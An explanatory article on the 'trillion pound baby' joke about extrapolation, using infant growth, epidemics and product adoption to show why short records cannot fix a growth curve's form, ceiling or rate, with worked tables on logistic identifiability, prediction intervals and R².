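# Why early points on a growth curve can mislead: the trillion pound baby argument

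## The trillion pound baby: the joke, its arithmetic and the basic growth curves

The trillion pound baby argument is an objection to forecasts that extend a short run of fast growth far into the future. It takes its name from a joke that circulated on social media in 2024, in which a parent notices that their three-month-old son has doubled his birth weight and concludes that he is "on track" to weigh 7.5 trillion pounds by age ten. People who raise the argument against a forecast are accusing the forecaster of reasoning as badly as this parent. They do so especially in disputes about artificial intelligence (AI), where some measures of ability and revenue have doubled within months and much depends on whether they keep doubling.

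The parent extrapolates from three months to ten years, which means using a curve fitted to observed points to predict values outside their range. Extrapolation is fine in itself. Fallacy Files, a website about errors in reasoning, gives the example of a boy who weighs 70 lb at ten, 80 lb at eleven and 90 lb at twelve. A straight line through the three weights gives 100 lb at thirteen, which is a sensible guess. The forecast distance, or how far a prediction reaches beyond the last observed point, is one year here, compared with two years of observations. At thirty, the same line gives 270 lb. The website calls stretching a trend recklessly far "over-extrapolation", and the parent in the joke is an extreme case, predicting 117 months ahead from three months of observations, a distance 39 times the length of the record.

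Besides extrapolating too far, the parent has only two measurements, has picked one of many curves that would fit them, and has ignored everything people know about how children grow. A serious forecast can have just one of these flaws. Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake and predict a slowdown years too early.

### From a joke to a stock phrase

By the summer of 2024, both sides of the debate over AI were using examples of bad forecasts against each other. The journalist Kelsey Piper, in *Two ways to go wrong in predicting AI* (2024), compared the baby post with a well-known chart in which the International Energy Agency's forecasts repeatedly fall short of the actual growth of solar power. The agency kept expecting exponential growth to level off, whereas the parent mistook ordinary growth for exponential growth. People who expected larger AI models to keep improving accused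 the sceptics of repeating the agency's error. The sceptics answered that trend lines for AI were hardly more serious than "my baby will weigh 7.5 trillion pounds." Piper sided with neither camp, and argued that drawing or mocking trend lines could not settle the matter without detailed study of what was driving the growth.

The joke has since become a label. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus applies the name "trillion pound baby fallacy" to forecasts of AI ability and revenue, and says he has used it often.

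The idea is much older than the post. *His Weight Gain is Slowing Down (2014)*, a case report for paediatricians, describes a healthy infant whose parents worried because his weight had slipped from the middle of the growth chart to somewhat below it. The attending physician showed them that the chart climbs steeply for the first three months and then flattens. She told them that at his early rate he would be "Dad's size when he is 2 years old". She used this absurd extrapolation to reassure them, since a child whose weight gain did not slow would be the one to worry about.

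Before the trillion pound baby, the best-known joke about extrapolation was in the webcomic xkcd. In *My Hobby*, a man shows a bride a graph with two points, no husbands yesterday and one today. He extends a straight line through them, tells her she will have over four dozen husbands by late next month, and recommends a bulk rate on wedding cake. The strip's extra caption applies the same method to a pregnancy to forecast hundreds of babies by the third trimester. The strip and the baby post share two main faults, using only two data points and forecasting far ahead, but they use different curves. The strip adds one husband a day, while the baby post doubles the gain each time, which is how the baby's weight reaches the trillions.

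### Forty doublings

The parent assumes exponential growth, that is, growth by a constant factor in each equal period, so that the doubling time never changes. With a doubling time of three months, ten years hold 120 / 3 = 40 doublings. Forty doublings multiply the starting weight by 2^40, which is about 1.1 trillion, and so

7 lb × 2^40 ≈ 7.7 trillion lb,

or some 3.5 billion metric tons. Seven pounds is a fair round figure for a newborn; The Conversation's *Sixteen pound baby born in Brazil* puts the typical weight at 7 lb 6 oz for boys and 7 lb 2 oz for girls. The 7.5 trillion of the joke answers to a birth weight of about 6 lb 13 oz. Whoever wrote it did the sum properly.

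The growth is modest for a while. The boy weighs 28 lb at six months, 112 lb on his first birthday and 1,792 lb on his second. He gains half of his final 7.7 trillion lb in the three months before he turns ten, because the last doubling always adds half of the total.

The result also depends heavily on the doubling time. In Marcus's version, the baby's weight doubles in four months. At that rate, 30 doublings bring it to about 7.5 billion lb, which is well short of a trillion and 1,024 (2^10) times less than 40 doublings would give.

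| Doubling time | Doublings in ten years | Weight at ten, from 7 lb at birth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 40 | 7.7 trillion lb |
| 4 months | 30 | 7.5 billion lb |
| 5 months | 24 | 117 million lb |
| 6 months | 20 | 7.3 million lb |

All four of these doubling times are plausible for a real child's first six months. According to the parents' guide KidsHealth, many babies have doubled their birth weight by four months, and most can be expected to have done so by the six-month checkup. The physician Evan Graber, in *Physical Growth of Infants and Children*, gives five months as typical, so the boy in the joke grew faster than usual. If a parent was unsure whether the doubling had taken three months or six, the two projections of the boy's weight at age ten would differ by a factor of about a million.

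None of the four answers is close to the actual weight of a ten-year-old, which is roughly 70 lb. That is ten times the birth weight, or about 3.3 doublings in ten years, and the first doubling takes only about five months.

Graber's figures also show why. A newborn loses a little weight, regains it within two weeks, and then gains about an ounce a day until three months and about a pound a month after that. Starting from 7 lb, this rule of thumb gives nearly 12 lb at three months, 14 lb soon after five months and about 21 lb at a year, which agrees with Graber's statement that birth weight triples by the first birthday. The daily gain in ounces stays constant for a while, so it becomes a smaller share of the baby's weight as the baby grows. An ounce a day is 0.9% of body weight for a 7 lb baby and 0.5% for a 12 lb one. When the gain drops to a pound a month, the daily share falls below 0.3%.

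So the infant was never growing exponentially. Piper also concludes that a growing infant is showing "normal growth", and that one doubling is no evidence of a fixed doubling time. An epidemic is different because it really does grow exponentially for a time before it meets a limit. A forecaster can go wrong in both cases, but an exponential curve does fit the epidemic until the limit begins to slow its growth.

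### Four growth curves

Four kinds of curve are common in arguments about growth. In the formulas below, y is the growing quantity, t is time, and the other letters are constants that the forecaster estimates from the data.

**The straight line**, y = a + b·t, adds the same amount b in every period, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. A child whose weight rises in a straight line from 7 to 14 lb in three months needs six more months to reach 28 lb, and another twelve to reach 56 lb.

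In a **power law**, y = a·x^b, multiplying x by a fixed factor multiplies y by a fixed factor. The area of a square, for example, follows a power law with an exponent b of 2, so doubling the side quadruples the area. When x is time, each doubling of y takes longer than the last, though if b is greater than 1 the intervals lengthen more slowly than on a straight line. A power law in time also needs a starting moment from which to count, and changing that moment changes the forecast.

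**The exponential**, y = a·2^(t/T), has a constant doubling time T. CITP Blog's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* uses an equivalent description: the increase in a thing is proportional to its present size. Money at compound interest grows this way, as do bacteria with enough food. The same curve is often written as y = a·e^(r·t), where e is the constant 2.718… and r is the growth rate; the doubling time is 0.693 / r.

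**The logistic curve**, y = K / (1 + c·e^(−r·t)), is the most common sigmoid, or S-shaped curve. It starts out almost exponential and levels off at K, the ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* explains the shape with an epidemic. Each patient infects others, so cases multiply until few uninfected people remain. Growth as a share of present size equals r·(1 − y/K). While y is a small fraction of K, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is nearly exponential. As y approaches K, the bracket goes to zero, and so does growth. Growth stops accelerating and starts to slow at the inflection point, which comes at exactly half the ceiling, so the quantity never doubles again after that.

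The four curves are easiest to tell apart on a graph with the right axes. On an ordinary axis, equal distances represent equal amounts, so the step from 7 to 14 lb is as long as the step from 14 to 21. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 7 to 14 lb is as long as the step from 14 to 28. On an ordinary graph tall enough for 7.7 trillion lb, the baby's growth curve looks flat for most of the first nine years and reaches only a sixteenth of the full height at age nine. A logarithmic graph makes the early growth visible, because the curve rises by the same distance with each of the forty doublings.

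| Curve | Ordinary axes | Logarithmic vertical axis | Both axes logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Straight | Steep at first, then flatter and flatter | Nearly level, then a steady climb |
| Power law (exponent above 1) | Bends upward | Steep at first, then flatter and flatter | Straight, with slope b |
| Exponential | Bends upward, ever more sharply | Straight; the slope gives the doubling time | Bends upward |
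| Logistic curve | S-shaped | Straight at first, then bends over to level | Bends upward, then levels off |

The straight entries follow from taking logarithms. For the exponential, log y = log a + (t/T)·log 2, which is a straight line in t. For the power law, log y = log a + b·log x, which is a straight line in log x. Analysts who suspect exponential growth therefore plot their data on a logarithmic vertical axis and check whether the points fall on a straight line. This check is weak when there are few data points, because any two points lie on a straight line whatever the axes.

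### Many curves through two weighings

Suppose the parent has only two measurements, 7 lb at birth and 14 lb at three months, and is free to choose the growth curve.

A straight line through the two weights rises by 7 lb every three months, or 2⅓ lb a month. Over 120 months that adds 280 lb, so the boy would weigh 287 lb at ten. That is about four times what a ten-year-old really weighs, but some people do weigh that much.

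For a power law the clock cannot start at birth, since the curve begins at zero and the newborn already weighs 7 lb. Conception is the natural starting moment. Counting nine months of pregnancy, the boy weighs 7 lb at month 9 and 14 lb at month 12, so his weight doubles whenever his age since conception grows by a third. That fixes the exponent:

b = log 2 / log(12/9) ≈ 2.41.

His tenth birthday falls in month 129, when his weight on this curve is 7 × (129/9)^2.41, or about 4,300 lb. After the doubling the parent saw, the next takes four months and the one after that takes more than five. By the age of ten his weight has doubled a little over nine times, compared with forty times on the exponential curve.

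The exponential gives 7.7 trillion lb, as before.

A logistic curve has three constants, so two points are not enough to determine it. For every ceiling above 14 lb, there is a logistic curve that passes exactly through both weighings. If the parent sets the ceiling at 70 lb, the forecast for the boy's weight at ten is 70 lb. A ceiling of 1,000 lb gives a forecast of 1,000 lb, and a ceiling of a million pounds gives a million. In each case the curve flattens long before his tenth birthday, so the forecast is just the ceiling the parent chose. Even the curve with the correct ceiling describes childhood poorly, since it puts the boy at 52 lb on his first birthday and 69 lb on his second, with hardly any growth after that.

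| Curve through 7 lb and 14 lb | 6 months | 1 year | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 21 lb | 35 lb | 287 lb |
| Power law in time since conception | 24 lb | 54 lb | about 4,300 lb |
| Exponential | 28 lb | 112 lb | 7.7 trillion lb |
| Logistic curve with a ceiling of 70 lb | 25 lb | 52 lb | 70 lb |

All four curves fit the parent's two weighings exactly. Three months later the highest is still only a third above the lowest. At one year it is about three times the lowest, and at ten years about a hundred billion times. The two weighings give the parent no reason to prefer one row of the table over another, so confidence in any of the four forecasts has to come from something other than the data.

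Scientists and engineers have the same problem with records much longer than two points. Explain xkcd's *Curve-Fitting* discusses a strip that repeats one small, noisy cloud of points with a different curve through it each time, and comments on what each choice of curve suggests about the person who chose it. In MathForCollege's *Extrapolation is a Bad Idea*, a dialogue for students of numerical methods, an instructor shows a would-be investor two extrapolations from the same data. One uses a polynomial, a single formula built from powers of the variable, and misses the later value by 962%. The other uses a spline, a chain of short curves joined smoothly end to end, and misses by 205%. Even the smaller error makes the forecast useless to an investor, and neither error was apparent within the range of the data.

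A forecast can depend heavily on which quantity is extrapolated. A reader once asked xkcd how tall people would become if they kept growing at the pace of their first month, when a baby of about 50 cm grows 4.4 cm. Extended as a straight line, this gives a child of 169 cm, the average adult height in the United States, at two years and three months. The physician's remark about "Dad's size" was therefore close for length. At ten the child is 5.8 m tall and, with an adult's proportions, weighs over a metric ton. Weight rises much more steeply than length because the weight of a body that keeps its shape is proportional to the cube of its length. The straight line for length starts from zero about eleven months before birth, not far from conception, and weight follows a power law with an exponent of 3 in the time since then.

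Weighing the boy again can rule out some of the curves, but the one that still fits may mislead. At six months the straight line predicts 21 lb and the exponential 28 lb, a difference any bathroom scale can detect. If he has gained a pound a month since the second weighing, in line with Graber's rule, he now weighs 17 lb, less than any of the four curves in the table predicted. That rules out the straight line, the table's power law and the exponential. A logistic curve can still fit because its ceiling can be adjusted, and exactly one passes through 7, 14 and 17 lb. Its ceiling is 17.8 lb, which would mean that the boy had almost finished growing at six months old.

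## Why early data cannot show where growth will slow down

When the parent weighs the boy a third time, a logistic curve fits the weights perfectly but predicts that he has almost stopped growing. More weighings in the same few months would not help much. The ceiling of an S-shaped curve has almost no effect on early readings, so those readings contain almost no information about it. The same problem arises with epidemics, product sales and animal populations, and it follows from the equation behind the logistic curve.

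### The ceiling drops out of the equation

Let y be the growing quantity, k its growth rate in the absence of any limit, and L its ceiling (the r and K of the logistic formula given earlier). The logistic curve is the solution of

y′ = k·y·(1 − y/L),

where y′ is the amount added per unit of time and the bracket is a damping term, the factor by which the ceiling holds growth back. When y is 1% of L, the bracket is 0.99 and the equation is very nearly that of exponential growth,

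y′ = k·y.

The ceiling, L, does not appear in the approximate formula for early growth. A forecaster can estimate the growth rate, k, from this stretch of the curve, but not L, because a ceiling ten times as high would have produced practically the same readings.

Suppose the quantity starts at 1, and let E be the level that a pure exponential with the same k would have reached at a given moment. Solving the equation gives

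y = E / (1 + (E − 1)/L).

| Doubling times elapsed | Pure exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 24 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 56 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

After three doubling times, the two logistic curves reach 7.5 and 7.9. Few counts of patients, customers or users are accurate enough to show this gap of about 6%. After ten doubling times, the curves reach 91 and 506, and the pure exponential reaches twice the higher figure.

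The forecaster's problem is harder than the table suggests, because k is also unknown, and exponential growth at a slightly lower rate can look like growth toward a nearby ceiling. For example, a pure exponential with a growth rate about 3% below k can start at 1 and reach 7.5 at the same time as the curve with a ceiling of 100, and the two never differ by more than 1.6% along the way. By the tenth doubling time, the exponential has reached 817, nine times the height of the curve with the ceiling.

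Three exact readings would be enough to find the ceiling, provided the curve really was logistic. On the curve with a ceiling of 100, the readings after one, two and three doubling times are 1.98, 3.88 and 7.48. If the first two are exact and the third is slightly wrong, the logistic curve through the three points changes as follows.

| Error in the third reading | Ceiling of the logistic curve through the points |
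|---|---|
| 5% too low | 27 |
| 1% too low | 65 |
| None | 100 |
| 1% too high | 215 |
| 2% too high | None: growth appears faster than exponential |

### Damping that starts late

The example so far assumes logistic damping. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) drops that assumption and gets a stronger result. The paper grew out of an online appeal, *Maths writer/cowritter needed*. According to the appeal, researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford all knew the problem but could find no standard reference for it in the statistics literature.

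They replace the bracket with a general damping function H:

y′ = k·y·H(y).

The damping function H is close to 1 while y is small and falls to 0 as y approaches L. The logistic curve is the special case H = 1 − y/L, and there is often little reason to expect it. Armstrong's earlier post *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* explains that for a contagion to follow this curve, everyone would need the same number of friends, picked at random from the whole population, and would have to meet them equally often and in equally risky situations. Then, once half the population had caught the disease, half of each patient's friends would already have had it, and growth relative to the number infected would be half its initial rate. In real epidemics, people's friends know each other, some people have far more contacts than others, and people change their behaviour once they hear of the disease, all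 of which change the shape of H. Armstrong drew curves for several damping functions, all with the same initial value and slope, and they ended up far apart.

One family of damping functions makes the point without any noise at all:

H = min(1, 2 − 2y/L).

While y is below half the ceiling, 2 − 2y/L is greater than 1, so H equals 1 and growth is exactly exponential. After that, H falls in a straight line to 0 at the ceiling. Here are the curves with ceilings of 100 and 1,000, again starting from 1.

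| Doubling times elapsed | Pure exponential | Late damping, ceiling 1,000 | Late damping, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 7 | 128 | 128 | 87 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 807 | 99.8 |

The three curves are identical until the lowest reaches 50, its inflection point, where its growth starts to slow. So it matches a curve with a ceiling of a million, or with no ceiling, throughout its accelerating phase. A forecaster could not tell them apart even with unlimited, perfectly accurate readings from that phase.

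A curve's parameter is identifiable if data can determine its value. Sharp, Browning and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry*, distinguish two ways this can fail. A parameter lacks structural identifiability if even an infinite amount of noise-free data would not determine its value. It lacks practical identifiability if the available data are too few or too noisy to do so. With late damping, the ceiling is structurally unidentifiable from readings below half its height. With logistic damping, it is identifiable in principle but only weakly so in practice, as the table of small errors showed.

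Late damping is a simple mathematical device, but something like it can easily happen when one cause drives early growth and another ends it. Armstrong gives the example of a new technology whose first buyers are enthusiasts. The moment when sales stop accelerating depends on a large group of more cautious people who have not bought yet. If they respond to different things than the enthusiasts do, early sales cannot show when or where the curve will flatten.

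### Where the information about the ceiling lies

Readings higher up a logistic curve reveal more about its ceiling, L. Raising the ceiling by 10% lifts the curve by only about 0.5% when it is at 5% of its ceiling, but by about 5% at the halfway point and 9.5% near the top. Readings reveal less about the growth rate, k, as the curve levels off, because the effect of a small change in k contains the factor 1 − y/L. Sandberg and colleagues describe this as a handover, with readings sensitive mainly to k before the inflection point and mainly to L after it. Daly, Gavaghan and colleagues (2018), in *Inference-based assessment of parameter identifiability in nonlinear biological models*, had already shown with simulated data that readings from different parts of the curve constrain different parameters.

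Extra early readings are a poor substitute for later ones. Suppose every reading has the same measurement error, and the forecaster already knows the growth rate k and the starting value. The information that a reading y gives about the ceiling L is then roughly proportional to the fourth power of y/L, so it would take about 625 readings at a tenth of the ceiling to match one reading at half the ceiling.

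The mathematics blog post *Trying to fit a logistic curve* generated points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, and used standard software to estimate the ceiling. With 16 points from the early part of the curve, up to a height of about 0.12, the software found no answer. It also failed when the points extended to the inflection point. When they extended to a height of 0.88, the estimates of the ceiling in repeated trials ranged from 0.83 to 1.70, and with points up to 0.95 they ranged from 0.90 to 1.18. Generating more early points did not solve the problem. A reader of the post who tried 10,000 early points with a different statistical method estimated the growth rate well but the ceiling poorly.

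Passing the inflection point does not guarantee a good estimate either. Sharp and colleagues used values fitted to field data to simulate the regrowth of a coral reef in which coral eventually covers about 80% of the area. They tried to recover the growth rate and the ceiling from readings at two dates, when the coral covered about 8% and 66%. The range of plausible ceilings was still extremely wide. They suggest that the early reading may have contained no information about the ceiling, leaving the later one as the only evidence. When the readings came only from the middle and end of the regrowth, the growth rate and the starting level could not be determined instead.

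Even if everything else goes well, a forecaster needs a minimum amount of data to estimate the ceiling reliably. *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (Baek, Farias and colleagues, 2020) proved a lower bound on that amount for two standard models. One is the SIR model of epidemics, which tracks susceptible, infected and recovered people, and the other is the Bass model from marketing, in which people adopt a product partly on their own initiative and partly by imitating earlier adopters. If N people will eventually adopt, an unbiased estimate of N needs at least on the order of N^(2/3) adoptions to be reliable. For a million eventual adopters, that is around 10,000, or 1% of the total.

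A quantity growing exponentially from one to a million spends two-thirds of that time reaching 10,000, which is only one per cent of the final size. Baek and colleagues accordingly found that forecasters cannot predict the total number of infections until about two-thirds of the way to the peak in new infections. The same holds for adoptions of a product when imitation drives nearly all of them. The growth rate is much easier to learn, and in the SIR model the number of observations it requires does not depend on the population size, N.

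The theorem gives the earliest date at which a forecast can succeed, but a forecast made then may still fail. The theorem also assumes that the model is correct and that the forecaster already knows the other parameters. In records of real flu seasons, about half the forecasts of the peak were still off by more than 50% at the two-thirds mark, and about 40% were still that far off when the peak arrived.

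In *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026) simulated noisy epidemics from a generalised logistic curve with a final size of 20,000 cases, then fitted the same kind of curve to longer and longer portions of each. The final size was the hardest of the three parameters to estimate. In the noisier simulations, uncertainty about it could even increase as growth began to slow, but it fell sharply once the data extended past the peak in new cases.

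### Inflection points that keep pace with the calendar

Ceilings fitted to early data tend to be wrong in a consistent way. If the errors were random, the ceilings might be too high as often as too low, and a careful forecaster would notice how widely they scatter. Sandberg and colleagues simulated a contagion and fitted logistic curves to the data available on successive dates. The fitted inflection point, where growth begins to slow, kept landing near the date of the forecast.

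The logistic equation explains much of this. Growth as a share of present size is k·(1 − y/L), so if a fit shows that share to be 10% below k, it puts y at 10% of its ceiling, L. A logistic curve at that point is only about 3.2 of its initial doubling times from its inflection point. The distance is two doubling times for a 20% fall and 4.2 for a 5% fall. If the fit shows no fall, it gives no finite ceiling. A slowdown small enough to imply a distant inflection point is usually too small to measure, so any slowdown that the fit does pick up, including a chance dip, implies an inflection point in the near future or the recent past.

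The growing boy is an extreme example. From three months of age he gains a pound a month, so he weighs 14, 17, 20 and 23 lb at three, six, nine and twelve months. A parent who fits a logistic curve to the first three of these weighings gets a ceiling of 34 lb and an inflection point at six months. At twelve months, the last three weighings give a ceiling of 40 lb and an inflection point at nine months. A logistic curve is almost straight near its inflection point, so as long as the boy gains weight steadily, the fitted inflection point falls exactly at the middle of the last three weighings, and the parent will always conclude that growth began to slow three months ago.

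Marketing researchers found the same drift in sales forecasts decades ago. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, noted that when researchers fit a Bass model without knowing the ceiling, their estimate of it is often close to the number of people who have already adopted. As later observations come in, the estimated strength of imitation tends to fall. Both patterns would be expected if the fitted curve approaches its ceiling near the end of the available data, so that the analyst has to stretch it each time new sales data arrive.

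### Why a fitted ceiling looks more certain than it is

Statistical software usually reports a fitted ceiling with a confidence interval, a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability. The interval accounts for noise in the readings but assumes that the chosen form of curve is correct. A logistic fit assumes that the faint damping at the start and the strong damping near the top follow the same rule. Without this assumption, early readings cannot be used to estimate the ceiling. If the assumption is false, more early data will narrow the interval around a wrong value.

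The late-damping curve with a ceiling of 100 is exactly exponential below 50, so a logistic fit to noise-free readings from that stretch would show no ceiling and no uncertainty about that result. It is just as easy to estimate a ceiling that is too low. If a product has nearly run out of enthusiasts but has not yet reached the wider public, sales growth slows for a while, and a logistic fit will estimate the whole market at about the number of enthusiasts.

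A good fit to past data does not show that a curve has the right form. *Predicting the future with data+logistic regression* (2020) fitted logistic curves to the number of lines of code in the Linux operating-system kernel, using only the data up to each of four dates. The post points out that the software fits a logistic equation because someone chose that equation. A cubic polynomial, which has no ceiling, also fitted the existing data very well. The software drew 95% confidence bounds around the cubic's extension into the future, and the post asks whether any reader believes that prediction. *Think before you fit* (2025), a guide for biologists who build such models, warns that when data only weakly constrain a model's parameters, its predictions beyond those data can be unreliable.

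The uncertainty intervals can mislead even when the model has the correct form. Karami and colleagues simulated epidemics and fitted them with the same models that had generated them. When the records were short and noisy, some intervals were fairly narrow but still missed the true value.

Fitting an S-curve to growth data too early can produce poor forecasts. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) compared five models of household solar adoption. A Bass model, which fits an S-curve to the total number of adopters, missed the later quarterly figures by 47% on average, the largest error of the five. The most accurate model, which was based on the choices of individual households, missed by 16%. The paper attributes the Bass model's failure to the early stage of adoption, when the data had not yet taken on an S-shape.

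The main remedy is to look beyond the growth curve for information about the ceiling. Armstrong points out that a disease cannot infect more people than there are, whatever the shape of the damping function. Knowledge of similar diseases and of how people mix can lower that limit. With an estimate of the ceiling, Armstrong would draw a pure exponential and then use informed guesses about the form of damping to estimate how far the real curve will lag behind it.

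The two damping functions used above give a rough idea of how much knowing the ceiling helps. With a ceiling of 100, the late-damping curve reaches its inflection point after 5.6 doubling times and the logistic curve after 6.6, so choosing the wrong form moves the date by one doubling time. Mistaking a ceiling of 1,000 for one of 100 moves the logistic curve's inflection point by more than three doubling times and makes the predicted final level wrong by a factor of ten.

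Forecasters who have no outside information can at least fit several damping functions and report how far the forecasts differ. If they can wait, data from after the turning point will improve the forecast more than a better fitting method will. For example, *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that estimates of the final size of the 2015–16 Zika outbreak in Brazil stabilized only once the data extended slightly past the turning point.

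### Forecasts of a plateau

People often cite the logistic curve against forecasts of endless growth. They are right that growth in a finite world has to stop and that past exponential growth is no evidence that it won't. But a forecast that growth will level off at a particular height or by a particular date needs a value for L, the height of the ceiling, and the early readings cannot provide one. Replacing an exponential with a fitted S-curve therefore adds a claim about the ceiling that the data do not support, even though it may look like the cautious choice.

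Early data can rule out ceilings that are too low. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* describes this for simulated measurements of spheroids, small balls of cells grown in the laboratory. From 22 readings over the first five days, the analysis established that the maximum size had to exceed the sizes already observed, but it could not set an upper limit. Such a bound allows a plateau just above the latest reading or one a thousand times higher.

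Not knowing the ceiling matters less for short-range forecasts. In the logistic example, suppose a forecaster has seen growth up to about 8 and predicts 16 one doubling time later. That prediction is 15% too high if the ceiling is 100, and under 2% too high if it is 1,000. Seven doubling times ahead, the same assumption of continued doubling predicts 1,024, while the true value is 91 with the lower ceiling and 506 with the higher one. A forecaster who trusts a fitted ceiling of 100 when the true one is 1,000 makes an error of similar size in the other direction, predicting 91 when the quantity reaches 506.

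Astral Codex Ten accepts that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid and objects only to assuming that this will happen at the moment of the analysis. Its example is an S-curve that researchers fitted in early 2026 to measurements of AI ability by the evaluation group METR. The same objection applies to any forecast of a plateau based only on the shape of the early curve, because predicting when growth will slow requires knowing something about what will slow it.

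## How errors in a few data points widen a forecast

Even if a forecaster knew that growth would stay exponential for the whole forecast period, a short record would still give a wide range of forecasts. The choice of curve and the unidentifiable ceiling would no longer matter, but the forecaster would still have to estimate the growth rate, and a small error in the rate compounds with every year of the projection.

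Fast growth sometimes produces only a short record. In *Characterizing the Initial Phase of Epidemic Growth on some Empirical Networks*, Spricer and Trapman (2017) simulated epidemics on networks taken from real data, such as friendships on a social website and co-authorship among physicists. When every infected person infected all their contacts, the early phase on most of these networks ended in as few as three or four generations. Spricer and Trapman had to slow the epidemics artificially to get enough early growth to study.

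### The range around a fitted line

Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, so the usual method is to take logarithms of the readings and fit a straight line to them. With logarithms to base 2, the line is

log₂ y = a + b·x,

where x is time in years and b is the growth rate in doublings per year. The individual readings miss the line by random errors with a standard deviation of σ doublings. Taking logarithms suits data whose errors are a similar percentage of each reading, whether the reading is large or small.

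If the forecaster extends the line to a date x, the variance of the error in the prediction is

σ²·[1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²].

Here n is the number of points, the xᵢ are their dates and x̄ is the average date. Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response* derives the formula by adding the scatter of a new reading to the uncertainty about the line. The 1 in the bracket is the new reading's own error, which would remain even if the forecaster knew the line perfectly. The 1/n term comes from uncertainty about the line's height at the average date, and the last term comes from uncertainty about its slope. This last term grows with the square of the distance from the average date to the forecast date, and shrinks as the forecaster collects more points or spreads them over a longer time.

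The forecaster usually has to estimate σ from the scatter of the points around the line. To get a 95% range, they take the square root of the variance and multiply it by a multiplier that depends on n − 2. Purdue University's *Critical Values for Student's t-Distribution* gives a multiplier of 4.303 for four points and 2.228 for twelve. As the number of points grows, the multiplier approaches 1.96.

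The resulting range is for the logarithm of the forecast, measured in doublings. A range of plus or minus d doublings therefore runs from the forecast divided by 2^d to the forecast multiplied by 2^d.

In this example, the data points are one year apart and the forecast is for seven years after the last one. The points have a scatter of 0.3 doublings, so a typical reading is about 23% too high or 19% too low.

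| | Four yearly points | Twelve yearly points |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the record to forecast date | 8.5 years | 12.5 years |
| Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² | 5 | 143 |
| Bracket | 1 + 0.25 + 14.45 = 15.70 | 1 + 0.08 + 1.09 = 2.18 |
| Standard deviation of the prediction | 1.19 doublings | 0.44 doublings |
| Multiplier | 4.303 | 2.228 |
| 95% range | ±5.1 doublings | ±0.99 doublings |
| As a factor either way | 35 | 2.0 |

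If the fitted line doubles every year, the twelve-point and four-point records both give a forecast of 128 times the present level in seven years. The range runs from 65 to about 250 times with twelve points, and from less than 4 to more than 4,000 times with four.

Nearly all of the variance in the four-point forecast comes from the slope. The longer record helps both because it has more points and because it covers more time. Twelve points squeezed into the same three years as the original four give a factor of 3.7, while four points spread over eleven years give 5.4. Either change would improve the forecast a good deal, provided that the errors in closely spaced readings are independent.

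With three yearly points, the multiplier is 12.7 and the range extends by a factor of about four million above and below the forecast. The parent in the joke has only two points, which leave no scatter from which to estimate σ, so the formula gives no range.

Even these ranges are optimistic. Penn State restricts the formula to values of x within the scope of the model. A forecast seven years past the data is outside that scope unless other evidence shows that the line continues. The formula also requires errors that are independent and normally distributed, with the same variance throughout. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) found that such ranges tend to be too narrow in practice, because forecasts of new data are often less accurate than the fit to the old data suggests.

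### A high R² on a steep trend

People who present a growth trend often quote R², the share of the variation in the readings that the fitted line accounts for, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a straight line with slope b it is approximately

R² = b²·Var(x) / (b²·Var(x) + σ²),

where Var(x) is the variance of the dates. A steeper trend or a longer record therefore raises R² even if the scatter stays the same. Twelve yearly points with a scatter of 0.3 doublings give an R² of about 0.99 if the quantity doubles every year. If it grows by 7% a year, R² is about 0.57. The seven-year forecast has the same range in both cases, a factor of 2 either way.

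A high R² is also weak evidence that the curve has the right form. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University (2015) include a simulation where the true curve falls and then rises, yet a straight line fitted to the data has an R² of 0.745. The University of Virginia Library ran a version with a much wider range of x, and R² rose to 0.85, although the straight line was just as wrong.

The growing boy is a more extreme case. Suppose his weight follows the power law from the earlier table, with 7 lb at birth and 54 lb on his first birthday, and his parent weighs him every month that year without error. An exponential fitted to these thirteen weighings has an R² of 0.99. It predicts a weight of about 4 billion lb at age ten, while the power law gives 4,300 lb. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) concludes that a low R² can count against a proposed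 curve, but is so rare in practice, whatever the true form, that R² is of little use.

### Moving the start date

The first and last points have the most influence on a fitted slope. In the four-point example, a last reading that is 0.3 doublings too high raises the seven-year forecast by 79%, and a first reading that is too low by the same amount raises it by 61%. With twelve points, the same errors raise it by 12% and 9%. An analyst's choice of where to begin a short record can therefore change the forecast a lot, perhaps without the analyst meaning it to.

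Global temperatures are a well-known example, though on an ordinary axis. The year 1998 was exceptionally warm because of a large El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific Ocean. The HadCRUT4 temperature record had a trend of 0.26 °C per decade over the fifteen years ending in 1998. The climate science blog RealClimate calculated a trend of 0.03 °C per decade in the same record from August 1997 to August 2012. It argues that a noisy record allows many true statements about past trends, but few of them are informative about the future. In the National Academies' *Frontiers in Decadal Climate Variability* (2016), the US government scientist Huai-Min Zhang criticises using 1998 as a starting point for judging the trend over a decade or so. Zhang said that with corrected data, the trend for 1998–2012 was not significantly different from the trend for 1951–2012.

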